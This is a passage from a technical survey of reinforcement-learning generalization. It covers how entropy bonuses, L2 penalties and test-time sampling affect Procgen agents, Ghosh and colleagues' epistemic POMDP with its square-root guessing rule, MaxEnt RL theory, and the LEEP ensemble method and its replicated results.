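Adding randomness helped more than an L2 penalty in CoinRun, but the L2 penalty often helped more on simulated robots. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, compared six regularizers across four algorithms and nine control tasks, with five runs for each combination. They counted a regularizer as an improvement if its average return, minus one standard deviation, exceeded both the average return without regularization and a minimum return set for the task.

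By this measure, the entropy bonus improved results in 44% of the combinations of algorithm and task, and the L2 penalty in 53%. The results differed greatly between algorithms. With A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, the entropy bonus helped in 78% of cases and the L2 penalty in 33%. With PPO, the entropy bonus helped in 22% and the L2 penalty in 67%.

One example shows that raising action entropy isn't enough to get L2's benefit. It comes from PPO on a humanoid body, a task on which the standard settings work badly:

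| Regularizer | Return | Action entropy | Size of policy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,485 ± 302 | −10.3 | 30.7 |
| Entropy bonus | 3,805 ± 349 | 4.5 | 31.0 |
| L2 penalty | 8,148 ± 335 | 8.1 | 8.7 |

The entropy bonus made the policy far more random but barely changed the return. The L2 penalty more than doubled the return and made the policy even more random, although it doesn't reward randomness. Liu and colleagues suggest that small weights make overfitting less likely and training easier. In Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues' experiments on chaotic systems, early entropy bonuses often coincided with smaller weights, but in CoinRun the bonus left the weights about the same size.

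The two rankings are compatible. Liu and colleagues tested each agent in its training environment, so their results concern how well the regularizers help an agent learn a task. An L2 penalty can rank first in that comparison and still help less on unseen levels.

### The same policy with and without sampling

Neither of these comparisons shows whether a policy needs to act randomly at test time. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested this directly on eight Procgen games. PPO trained on 200 levels of each game for 8 million steps, with an entropy coefficient of 0.01. Keshari then ran each finished policy in two ways, sampling its actions and always taking the most likely one, and compared both with uniformly random play. Three of the games show how much the results vary:

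| Game and levels | Sampled actions | Most likely actions | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, training | 5.74 | 3.76 | 2.94 |
| CoinRun, new | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Miner, training | 7.48 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Miner, new | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| FruitBot, training | 24.10 | 26.68 | −2.43 |
| FruitBot, new | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |

In CoinRun, where the maximum score is 10, most of the agent's advantage over random play disappears when it stops sampling its actions. In Miner, a digging game, always taking the most likely action scores worse on new levels than acting at random. Keshari suggests that a deterministic policy may keep repeating a move that fails, while random play would eventually get past the obstacle. FruitBot shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because its screen keeps scrolling, so the agent can't get stuck and random moves only make it less precise.

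Sampling helps in CoinRun and Miner, but its benefit isn't specific to unfamiliar levels. In CoinRun, it adds 1.98 points on training levels and 2.15 on new ones, while in Miner it adds more on training levels. These policies were also weak, and Keshari's CoinRun agents were clearly worse than the standard ones at this stage of training. An agent that already completes 99% of its training levels can't gain much on them from random actions, but it might still gain on new levels.

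Several of Procgen's 15 buttons often do the same thing, so a policy can spread probability across several buttons even when it strongly favors one move. In CoinRun, this accounted for 59% of the measured action entropy. The most likely button may therefore not produce the most likely move. Keshari checked for this by adding up the probabilities of buttons that have the same effect and choosing the most likely move. The scores didn't recover, and in CoinRun they fell to 2.71.

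The redundant buttons also make an entropy coefficient hard to interpret. An agent can earn part of the bonus by spreading its presses over equivalent buttons, which has no effect on the game. The same coefficient will therefore add different amounts of randomness to the agent's behaviour in different games.

### What could explain the gain

Cobbe and colleagues' result has at least five possible explanations. No published sweep of the entropy coefficient seems to distinguish between them, and no sweep from 2025 or 2026 seems to report scores on held-out levels.

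Learning the game better probably explains little of the agent's improvement on new levels. The standard CoinRun agent completed 99% of its 500 training levels and only 80% of new ones, so it had almost nothing left to gain in training. The explanation is much more plausible in harder games. Entropy bonuses can keep training from stopping at a poor solution, as in the five-by-five grid of Ahmed and colleagues, and a better player should do better on new levels too. Researchers could test this explanation by training with each entropy coefficient on an unlimited supply of levels, because any gain there can't come from reduced overfitting.

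Randomness may also slow memorization. If this delay is the only benefit, stopping an ordinary agent's training earlier should work just as well. Researchers could test this by comparing the best held-out scores that agents reach at any point in training, not just their final scores. They could measure the delay more directly by training agents on Zhang and colleagues' random rewards with different entropy coefficients and counting the steps each agent needs to memorize the mazes.

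A third possibility is that the entropy bonus leads the agent to see more of the game during training, which might also explain how the pushing robot coped with a displaced puck. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) suggests adding a maximum-entropy term for a similar reason, after finding that PPO solves new navigation tasks by recombining pieces of paths from training, but it does not measure the term's effect on generalization. Researchers could test wider coverage separately by starting an ordinary agent's training episodes in positions that a more random agent had reached, without changing the ordinary agent's entropy coefficient. Zhang and colleagues' random starts are a rough version of this test, and they helped only a little.

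The agent might instead learn to keep a safer distance from obstacles, because it has to allow for its own mistakes. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) provides some evidence for this from two control tasks, a pendulum and the one-legged hopper. Agents were trained without noise at several entropy coefficients, then tested with random noise added to the most likely action under their policy. Higher coefficients lowered the return but made the agents better at avoiding failure, because they stayed away from high-value states in which many actions lead to failure. This shows that an entropy bonus can produce robustness that remains after the agent stops sampling its actions, but the study tested only noise in a familiar task. The corresponding test in CoinRun would measure how often a single wrong button press would kill the character while agents play new levels using their most likely actions.

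Finally, random actions may free an agent that gets stuck on a new level. Testing every policy in a sweep with both sampled and most likely actions would check this. If a higher coefficient helps only when the agent samples, its benefit depends on randomness at test time. Keshari made this comparison at only one coefficient and says that a test within a single game still needs to vary the entropy. A second test would take an agent trained with a small bonus and make its sampling more random on new levels. If it then matches an agent trained with a large bonus, the large bonus wasn't needed during training.

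A good sweep of the entropy coefficient would also need to vary other settings. In *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization*, Song, Du and Jackson (2019) found that many training settings interact in their effect on generalization, and they ask whether researchers can safely add an entropy bonus without changing the discount factor. In robotics tasks, *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) found that the learning rate had the most influence on PPO's generalization gap. If researchers change only the entropy coefficient, a higher value may look better or worse depending on how well the fixed learning rate or discount factor suits it.

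## Guessing an image's label: why limited training can call for random actions

Agents sometimes get stuck on unfamiliar game levels, repeating a move that fails. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues trace this to limited training data. An agent that has seen only a few levels can't be sure how a new one works, so it faces a partially observed problem even though it can see the state. Their simplest example is a guessing game in which an exact formula gives the best amount of randomness.

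### What to do after a wrong guess

The game uses FashionMNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent gets one picture per episode and has to name its category. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent then guesses again for the same picture, up to 20 guesses. The agent trains on 10,000 pictures and is tested on new ones.

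The picture determines the label, so the task is fully observed, and the best policy is to name the right label immediately. Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent always makes the same guess when given the same picture, so it repeats a wrong guess until the episode ends.

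They compared DQN with two modified agents that make the same first guess. If that guess is wrong, one of them guesses at random from then on, while the other tries the network's second-ranked label, then its third, and so on. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but both modified agents did better than plain DQN on new pictures.

The paper shows the returns only as a graph, but a rough calculation explains the result. Suppose the first guess is right for 80% of new pictures:

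| Behaviour after a wrong first guess | Average wrong guesses per picture |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same guess | 4.0 |
| Guess uniformly among all ten labels | 1.8 |
| Eliminate labels, trying the rest in random order | 1.0 |
| Eliminate labels, with the second guess always right | 0.2 |

The agent that switches to random guessing needs memory, because it switches only after its first guess fails. The experiment therefore shows that ignoring feedback hurts performance. It doesn't test a memoryless policy that randomizes from the start, and the argument for that kind of policy is theoretical.

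### One environment out of many

After training, the agent can't tell which labelling of new pictures is correct, because many labellings agree on all 10,000 training pictures but disagree elsewhere. For one new picture, the labellings that assign "T-shirt" might have a combined probability of 80%, and those that assign "coat" 20%. This uncertainty is epistemic because the picture has only one true label.

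Ghosh and colleagues turn this uncertainty into a decision problem, which they name the epistemic POMDP. Let $D$ be the training data and $P(M\mid D)$ the probability, given those data, that $M$ is the true environment. Each episode begins by drawing an environment $M$ from this distribution, and the agent acts in $M$ until the episode ends. The agent sees the state but doesn't observe which environment it is in.

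The expected return in $M$ is $J_M(\pi)$, so a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP is

$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

Suppose the prior is correct, meaning that the true environment was drawn from the distribution the agent assumed before training. Then $P(M\mid D)$ gives the correct probabilities for the true environment after training, and the right side is the expected return at test time. The policy that does best in the epistemic POMDP therefore has the highest expected return at test time among all policies.

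Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics here is standard Bayesian reasoning. Their contribution is to apply it to a single test episode after training has ended. Earlier Bayesian work mostly studied agents that go on learning, which have time to explore thoroughly. An agent with one test episode should explore only if the information will improve its results before that episode ends.

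This objective averages over possible environments rather than taking the worst case, so a very unlikely environment has little effect on it unless its rewards are extreme. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes the framework as neutral towards ambiguity and applies it to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't collect more. It also distinguishes the framework from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to adapt across a range of tasks that actually vary. The epistemic POMDP has only one true environment, and it includes others only because the agent doesn't know which one is real.

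### Memory first, randomness second

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the best policy at test time generally uses memory, because what happens during an episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. If the agent has to be memoryless, the best policy is generally random.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proved both facts about partially observed problems much earlier, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. Their example has two states and two actions. The states look identical to the agent, but a different action is right in each. The right action earns a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action earns $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is.

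An agent that always takes the same action is right at most once. It then arrives in the state where that action is wrong and stays there, losing $R$ at every step. An agent that flips a coin breaks even on average. An agent that alternates between the two actions is wrong at most once and then right forever. With $R=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are:

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
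| Always the same action, starting in the better state | −8 |
| Coin flip at each step | 0 |
| Alternating actions, starting with the wrong one | 8 |
| Best policy for an agent that can see the state | 10 |

All these differences grow without limit as $R$ increases. The coin flip gains 8 points over the best deterministic memoryless policy, and remembering which action comes next gains at least another 8. Singh and colleagues excluded the alternating policy from their own method to avoid using memory, which made learning demanding at the time.

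Planning is still hard even when an agent is restricted to memoryless policies. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that Michael Littman showed finding the best memoryless policy to be NP-hard, so probably no method solves every case quickly. The paper also notes that memoryless policies still do fairly well in many partially observed tasks.

### The square-root rule

In the guessing game, the best memoryless policy has a simple form. Let $p_i$ be the probability that label $i$ is correct, and let $q_i$ be the probability with which the agent guesses it. If label $i$ is correct, each guess succeeds with probability $q_i$, so the agent needs $1/q_i$ guesses on average. If there is no limit on guesses, the expected number of wrong ones is

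$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}-1.$$

The agent has to minimize this while the $q_i$ sum to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ on that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ to zero gives

$$-\frac{p_i}{q_i^2}+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q_i=\frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{p_j}}.$$

The expected cost is convex in the $q_i$, so this is the minimum, and its value is $\big(\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}\big)^2-1$.

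For the picture that is a T-shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2, the square roots are in the ratio 2 to 1. The agent should guess "T-shirt" two thirds of the time:

| Strategy | Uses memory | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Guess "T-shirt", then "coat" if that fails | Yes | 0.2 |
| Guess "T-shirt" with probability 2/3 each time | No | 0.8 |
| Guess "T-shirt" with probability 0.8 each time | No | 1 |
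| Flip a coin each time | No | 1 |
| Always guess "T-shirt" | No | Unlimited: a fifth of episodes never end |

Surprisingly, guessing each label in proportion to its probability is no better than guessing uniformly. With $q_i=p_i$, every term of the sum equals 1, so the expected number of wrong guesses is one less than the number of possible labels, however confident the agent is. Uniform guessing gives the same number. The gain from guessing likely labels more often exactly cancels the loss when an unlikely label is correct.

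With ten labels, the differences are larger. Suppose one label has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each. Matching the probabilities and guessing uniformly both average 9 wrong guesses. The square-root rule averages 2.4, although it guesses the 91% label only about half the time. Elimination averages 0.45. A memoryless agent has to keep guessing unlikely labels on every picture, including the ones it would have got right the first time, because it can't wait until the likely label has failed.

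The rule also needs accurate probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks "T-shirt" has a probability of 99% when the data support only 80%. Under the square-root rule, it then guesses "coat" only 9% of the time, and its average number of wrong guesses rises from 0.8 to about 2.1, roughly twice as many as if it flipped a coin. The error doesn't affect elimination, which uses only the order of the labels.

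### Policies that are right almost everywhere

Ghosh and colleagues' Proposition B.1 shows that a policy can be optimal in nearly every environment that fits the training data and still do worse than random play on new levels.

Suppose the agent can stay or switch at every step, and staying gives a reward of 0 in every environment. Switching gives a reward of 1 in the environment the agent faces with probability 99%, and −200 in the one it faces with probability 1%. Always switching is optimal in 99% of cases, but its average reward is −1.01 per step. Choosing at random averages about −0.5.

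Random play wins here because it switches half as often, not because it is unpredictable. Always staying, a deterministic policy, beats both because it loses nothing. The example supports making a policy cautious, which an entropy bonus does poorly.

By Proposition B.2, the best memoryless policy may even consist entirely of actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments. Suppose there are now two ways to switch. In one environment, the first way gives a reward of 1 and the second gives −2, and in the other environment these rewards are reversed. If the environments are equally likely, each way of switching gives an average reward of −0.5. The best memoryless policy is again deterministic and always stays, although staying is not the best action in either environment.

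The best memoryless policy averages 0 in both examples. An agent that remembers its rewards can do much better by trying a switch once and continuing only if the reward is positive. Over 100 steps, its average return is 97 in the first example. In the second, it averages 98.5 if it changes to the other way of switching after a loss.

But memory doesn't always make the cautious action unnecessary. Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map that marks their enclosure, or it can peek through the windows until it finds them. Peeking succeeds 95% of the time in every zoo. The robot learns to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on the map and never peek. If it reads only 90% of new maps correctly, peeking is better. In any particular zoo, going straight to the right enclosure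 would be better still, but the robot doesn't know which enclosure that is.

These examples support the general claim that maximizing reward in the training environments can teach the wrong behaviour for new ones, but they give less support for acting randomly. Random actions make sense in the guessing game because the penalty for a wrong guess is small and the agent can try again. They are a bad idea when a wrong action carries a penalty of 200.

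### When maximum entropy gives the right policy

The square-root rule has the same form as the softmax policy that MaxEnt training produces. At an entropy coefficient of 1, that policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{r_a}$. If the designer sets the reward for guessing label $i$ to

$$r_i=\tfrac12\ln p_i,$$

then $e^{r_i}=\sqrt{p_i}$, and MaxEnt training gives exactly the best memoryless policy. For the T-shirt and the coat, the rewards are −0.11 and −0.80. Their difference is $\ln 2$, so the odds are 2 to 1, as they should be. If the designer leaves out the factor of one half, the policy matches the probabilities and does no better than a coin flip.

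Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, derived this result before the work on the epistemic POMDP. Their agent must reproduce an unknown target trajectory $\tau^*$, knowing only the probability $p(\tau)$ that each trajectory $\tau$ is the target. It makes one attempt per episode until it succeeds. If it produces the target with probability $\pi(\tau^*)$, it needs $1/\pi(\tau^*)$ attempts on average, so the calculation is the same as for labels and the best policy has $\pi(\tau)\propto\sqrt{p(\tau)}$.

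When each episode has only one step, the designer needs only the reward above. For longer tasks, there must also be a policy that produces trajectories in the required proportions. That may be impossible when the dynamics are random, because the agent can choose its actions but not the outcomes of chance events. Eysenbach and Levine prove that if such a policy exists, there is a reward for which MaxEnt training finds it. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't give a practical way to obtain that reward.

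They get a more concrete result when the probability of a target depends only on its final state and action. The designer then gives a reward only at the last step, equal to half the logarithm of that probability. Ghosh and colleagues restate the connection as Proposition B.3, under which MaxEnt training in certain goal-reaching problems optimizes an epistemic POMDP whose possible environments differ in their rewards.

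The formal task, though, requires an attempt to reproduce the target trajectory, not just reach the same goal. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and there is one route to the first and three to the second. If the designer gives both goals the same reward, MaxEnt training spreads the agent evenly over the four routes, so it visits the second goal 75% of the time. It then needs an average of 2.67 attempts to find the right goal, compared with 2 for an agent that visits each goal half the time. The entropy bonus favours the goal with more routes, just as it favoured the branch with more acceptable actions in the precise-control example.

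Eysenbach and Levine checked the one-step formula on ten randomly generated bandits with five arms each. In every bandit, MaxEnt training on noisy rewards with mean $\tfrac12\ln p_i$ approached the lowest possible number of attempts. This confirms the formula, but it doesn't show that training on an ordinary reward produces useful randomness, because they built the rewards from the true probabilities.

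They also suggest that MaxEnt methods may work well in practice because they always minimize the number of attempts for *some* set of beliefs. In a one-step task this is true, but it is equally true of any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Squaring the policy's probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the beliefs for which it is the best memoryless policy. For example, the softmax policy for rewards of 2 and 1, with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, is best for an agent that believes the first arm has an 88% chance of being the one it needs. Whether an actual agent should hold those beliefs depends on its data, which the entropy bonus does not reflect. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in other problems, a bonus that does not depend on what the agent is unsure of can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

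### When an agent doesn't need randomness

In *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, a blog post about the research, Ghosh (2021) says that generalizing well "necessitates adaptive or stochastic behaviors". The paper makes this claim only "in general", and several common situations don't require randomness.

An agent with memory never needs to act randomly. Everything it knows at a given moment is in its history of observations, actions and rewards. If this whole history counts as the state, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, and the argument for deterministic policies applies again. Elimination in the guessing game is one example of a deterministic policy that uses memory, and alternating actions in Singh and colleagues' problem is another. Eysenbach and Levine illustrate their theory with a physician who tries one medicine after another until the patient is cured. Their formula describes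 a physician who may prescribe the same failed medicine again, but one who keeps notes has no reason to choose the next medicine at random.

Randomness is also unnecessary if one deterministic memoryless policy is optimal in all the environments that fit the data. If a picture is labelled as a T-shirt in every possible labelling, the agent should always guess T-shirt, even if the labellings differ on thousands of other pictures. Environments can also differ without making randomness necessary, as the staying and switching examples show.

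With only one attempt, the agent should simply make its best guess. Randomness starts to pay only when the agent can repeat the same mistake often enough. Suppose there are two possible labels, the likelier one has probability $p$, and the agent may make at most $N$ guesses. If it guesses the likelier label with probability $q$ each time, the expected number of wrong guesses is

$$p\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-q)^k+(1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{N}q^k.$$

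At $q=1$, the slope of this expression is $-p+(1-p)N(N+1)/2$. If the slope is positive, lowering $q$ slightly below 1 reduces the cost, so a random policy beats a deterministic one. This happens when

$$\frac{N(N+1)}{2}>\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For the T-shirt and the coat, the right side is 4. With two guesses, a memoryless agent should say "T-shirt" both times. With three, it should say "T-shirt" about 88% of the time, and with 20, the share should be very close to the two thirds given by the square-root rule. If the agent is 99% sure, randomizing helps only when it has at least 14 guesses. Random actions therefore help little when the episode is short or the agent is confident.

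In a maze or platform game, whether the agent can repeat a mistake also depends on how the game responds. A wrong turn that leads somewhere new gives even a memoryless agent a new observation, and it may choose well from there. A move into a wall leaves the screen unchanged, so a deterministic memoryless agent will make the same move again. Ghosh describes maze agents that fail this way, and agents that loop by doubling back along their path. Keshari suggests a similar explanation for agents' low scores on Miner when they don't sample their actions, but those agents needed sampling on their training levels too, so unfamiliar levels can't be the whole reason.

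Elimination requires memory, and in the T-shirt example it needs only a quarter as many wrong guesses as the best random policy. But adding memory to the network isn't enough for an agent to learn elimination. An agent that labels all its training pictures correctly at the first attempt never has to recover from a wrong guess, so ordinary training doesn't teach it how. To learn elimination, or the right amount of randomness, the agent has to be unsure of some answers during training. Ghosh and colleagues try to create this uncertainty with an algorithm called LEEP, which trains several policies on different samples of the training levels and uses the disagreements between them.

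## Two mirror-image trees and a maze: randomness only where the agent is unsure

An entropy bonus rewards random actions in every state, including those where the agent already knows what to do. Ghosh and colleagues prove in their Proposition B.4 that this can greatly hurt performance when reaching a goal takes many correct actions in a row.

### A goal at one edge of the tree

The agent starts at the top of a binary tree and turns left or right at each level until it reaches a leaf. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal leaf, and the episode ends. If it reaches any other leaf, it receives nothing and returns to the top. The goal is the leftmost leaf in one version of the tree and the rightmost leaf in the other, and the two versions are equally likely given the training data. The agent can see its position but not which version it is in.

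The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the top and then never acts randomly again. In the left half of the tree it always turns left, and in the right half it always turns right, so half of its attempts reach the goal. (As in the two identical-looking rooms, an agent with memory would do better still by trying one side and then the other.)

Suppose it takes ten turns to reach a leaf, and another policy does the same thing but makes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the nine levels after the first. An attempt fails after one wrong turn, so this policy reaches the goal in $0.5\times0.9^9\approx19\%$ of its attempts. A uniformly random policy reaches it in $1/2^{10}$ of its attempts, or about 0.1%.

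Ghosh and colleagues' proof extends this to trees of any depth. If a policy's entropy in every state is at least some fixed positive amount, its chance of a wrong turn at each level is at least some positive number $\beta$. If reaching a leaf takes $n$ turns, the policy succeeds in at most $\tfrac12(1-\beta)^{n-1}$ of its attempts, averaged over the two versions. As the tree gets deeper, the policy's advantage over uniform play, as a fraction of the best policy's advantage, approaches zero.

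The depth needed for this is considerable. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected returns are:

| Turns to a leaf | Best memoryless policy | 10% error at each later level | Always left | Uniform play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.41 | Below 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.004 | 0.30 | Below 0.001 |

With ten turns, the policy that makes errors still does better than always turning left, which fails completely in one of the two versions. With 20 turns, the policy that makes errors does worse than always turning left.

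### Where the bonus puts its randomness

The proposition assumes a minimum entropy in every state, which MaxEnt training doesn't impose. A softmax policy can be almost deterministic wherever a mistake would greatly reduce its return. MaxEnt training still has a related problem, because the policy's randomness depends on the training rewards, which don't indicate what the agent is unsure of.

Suppose a designer trains a MaxEnt agent only in the version with the goal on the left. If the agent rarely makes mistakes, a wrong turn wastes one attempt whether it happens at the top or near the bottom, so the agent has little reason to be more random at the top, the only place where randomness would help. In the right half of the tree, no leaf gives a reward in this version, so all actions are equally good and the entropy bonus makes the agent choose between them with equal probability at each level.

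If the goal then turns out to be on the right, this agent does worse than one that acts uniformly at random. For example, if it turns right at the top 10% of the time, it reaches the goal in $0.1\times0.5^9$, or about 0.02%, of its attempts, which is a fifth of the random agent's rate.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the best memoryless agent might act deterministically in mazes like those it trained on and explore randomly in mazes where it is less confident. To do this, the agent needs a measure of its uncertainty, for which LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP) uses the disagreements between its policies.

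### Combining policies from several environments

The derivation starts with $n$ environments $M_1,\dots,M_n$, sampled from those that fit the training data. The designer wants a single memoryless policy $\pi$ with a high average return over all of them. Proposition 6.1 relates this average to the returns of $n$ separate policies, where $\pi_i$ acts only in $M_i$:

$$\frac1n\sum_i J_{M_i}(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_i J_{M_i}(\pi_i)-\frac{\sqrt2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2\,n}\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_i}\Big[\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)}\Big].$$

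Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and the expectation is over the states that $\pi_i$ visits in $M_i$. The KL divergence measures how far the action probabilities of $\pi_i$ are from those of $\pi$. If each policy $\pi_i$ does well in its own environment and $\pi$ imitates all of them closely, then $\pi$ must do well on average.

To prove this, Ghosh and colleagues write the difference in return between $\pi_i$ and $\pi$ as a sum over the states that $\pi_i$ visits. Each term is how much better $\pi_i$'s choice of action is than $\pi$'s in that state, which can't exceed the difference in their action probabilities times the largest possible difference in value. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the difference in probabilities by the square root of the KL divergence.

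The two trees show why training each policy separately isn't enough. Suppose one policy trains with the goal on the left and another with the goal on the right. The policy trained on the right-hand goal never enters the left half of the tree, so it doesn't learn what to do there and may turn left or right with equal probability. Averaging the two policies' probabilities gives the correct behaviour at the top, a coin flip, but at each later level in the left half, the average probability of turning left is only 75%. The right half has the mirror-image problem, so the combined policy succeeds in less than 4% of its attempts.

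Training the policies together solves this (Proposition 6.2). Each policy maximizes its own return minus a penalty for differing from the combined policy. The combination rule can be any that returns $\pi$ when all the policies equal $\pi$. If the penalty is large enough, the best solution gives a combined policy that is optimal among memoryless policies for the sampled environments.

The proof compares this solution with one in which all $n$ policies are copies of the best single policy. The copies incur no penalty, so their score is that policy's average return. The best solution scores at least as much, and by Proposition 6.1 its combined policy earns at least that score. In the trees, the penalty makes the right-hand policy sometimes turn left at the top. It has no reward of its own in the left half, so it copies the left-hand policy there.

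### How LEEP turns disagreement into randomness

LEEP draws levels at random from the training set, with replacement, to make a separate but overlapping list for each policy. It does this because sampling whole environments directly would require a model of what unseen game levels might look like. Each policy trains with PPO on its own list, and its loss includes the KL divergence from the combined policy, without the square root. The combined policy takes the largest probability that any policy gives each action and rescales the results to sum to 1.

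Suppose there are two policies and three actions:

| | Left | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Policy B, if it agrees | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Combined policy | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Policy B, if it disagrees | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Combined policy | 48.6% | 48.6% | 2.7% |

Combining the policies adds randomness only where they disagree. There, the combined policy chooses almost evenly between the two favoured actions and mostly avoids the action that neither policy favours. An entropy bonus would raise the probability of that action too.

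The penalty also makes each policy less certain. In the example where the policies disagree, policy A's KL divergence from the combined policy is 0.47. If policy A lowered its probability of going left to 60% and raised its probability of going right to 35%, the divergence would fall to 0.11.

Ghosh and colleagues chose the largest probability instead of the average because the best policy may need actions that look poor in most of the possible environments. Suppose three of four policies go left 90% of the time and one goes right 90% of the time. Averaging gives a 69% chance of going left and 26% of going right, but taking the largest probability for each action gives 48.6% for both, as before, so the one policy that favors right counts as much as the three that favor left.

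### What the theory leaves unexplained

LEEP gives its penalty a weight of 1, which is far too small for the guarantee in Proposition 6.2. With four policies, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the proposition requires a weight of at least 3,500 on the square-root penalty. With a discount factor of 0.999, the usual value on Procgen, the minimum is about 350,000.

The resampled levels are a more serious problem. In the guessing game, the agent is uncertain because the same new picture has different labels in different possible environments. Resampling doesn't create this conflict, because a training level has the same solution on every list that includes it. A policy that memorizes all the training levels is therefore optimal for all the sampled environments, and ordinary training already tends to find one. So Proposition 6.2 can't explain why LEEP would do better than ordinary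 training on new levels.

The differences between the lists offer a better explanation. If LEEP draws 200 times with replacement from 200 levels for every policy, each one misses about 37% of the levels. When one policy trains on a level, there is roughly a 75% chance that at least one of the other three has never trained on it. That other policy's action probabilities on the level show how well its training carries over. If it favors different actions, the penalty discourages the policy training on the level from becoming too certain.

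### Results on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP, using four policies, with PPO on Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, training on 200 levels at easy difficulty with five random seeds. Both methods used an entropy bonus, so the comparison isolates the effect of linking several policies. LEEP's four policies together received as many game steps as the single PPO policy. LEEP did better than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about equally well on BigFish, with less variation between seeds.

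They also ran Maze with only 50 training levels. PPO's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below the score of its untrained, random starting policy. LEEP's score did not fall this way. The PPO agent may have become confident enough to keep repeating wrong moves. Keshari found something similar on Heist with 200 levels. Training PPO for longer raised its score on training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but didn't change its score on new levels, which he couldn't distinguish from that of random play.

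Ghosh and colleagues give the returns only as graphs. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, later ran both methods for 50 million steps on the same four games, with eight seeds:

| Game | PPO, training | LEEP, training | PPO, new levels | LEEP, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.45 | 9.84 | 5.78 ± 0.39 | 6.78 ± 0.21 |
| Heist | 7.97 | 6.86 | 2.54 ± 0.45 | 4.42 ± 0.57 |
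| BigFish | 14.24 | 8.82 | 3.82 ± 1.98 | 5.50 ± 0.41 |
| Dodgeball | 8.88 | 6.22 | 3.71 ± 0.55 | 4.58 ± 0.47 |

LEEP does have an advantage on new levels, but it is small compared with the remaining room for improvement. Procgen's standard scale runs from 5 to 10 on Maze and from 3.5 to 10 on Heist, where the lower number is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. LEEP scores 1.8 points above that baseline on Maze and 0.9 above it on Heist, where PPO scores below the baseline.

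On the training levels, LEEP matched or exceeded PPO in the original report but did worse than PPO on three of the four games in Zisselman and colleagues' runs. Part of LEEP's smaller generalization gap on those three games therefore comes from learning the training levels less well.

Ghosh and colleagues chose the four games because earlier work had found large generalization gaps on them, and they tuned the penalty's weight on Maze. When Zisselman and colleagues tested all 16 Procgen games with 25 million training steps, LEEP's average score on new levels was below plain PPO's on 13 of them, though some of the differences were small. In many of these games, LEEP had failed to learn even the training levels. On Miner, it scored only 1.9 in training after 50 million steps, against 12.9 for PPO. Sharing the experience among four policies may slow learning, and a penalty tuned on one game may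 be too strong for others. Zisselman and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results of LEEP and another method on some games, so they used the published scores in those cases. Their other LEEP results may still understate what the method can do.

### Which parts of LEEP matter

On Maze and Heist, Ghosh and colleagues removed or replaced parts of LEEP. Without the disagreement penalty, a mixture of the policies still did better than PPO but worse than the full algorithm. Averaging the policies also did worse than taking the largest probabilities. They then tried Distral, which trains linked policies to learn several tasks faster, and found that it sped up learning on the training levels but didn't improve scores on new ones. Distral trains its policies on separate tasks or groups of tasks, not on overlapping samples of the whole training set as LEEP does.

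These comparisons don't separate the effect of where the policy is random from the effect of how random it is. When one policy disagrees with the others, taking each action's largest probability gives a more random policy than averaging does, and in Maze more randomness of any kind might help. A useful control would be PPO with a larger entropy bonus, tuned on Maze as carefully as LEEP's penalty was. Ghosh and colleagues took PPO's other settings from earlier work and don't report such a test.

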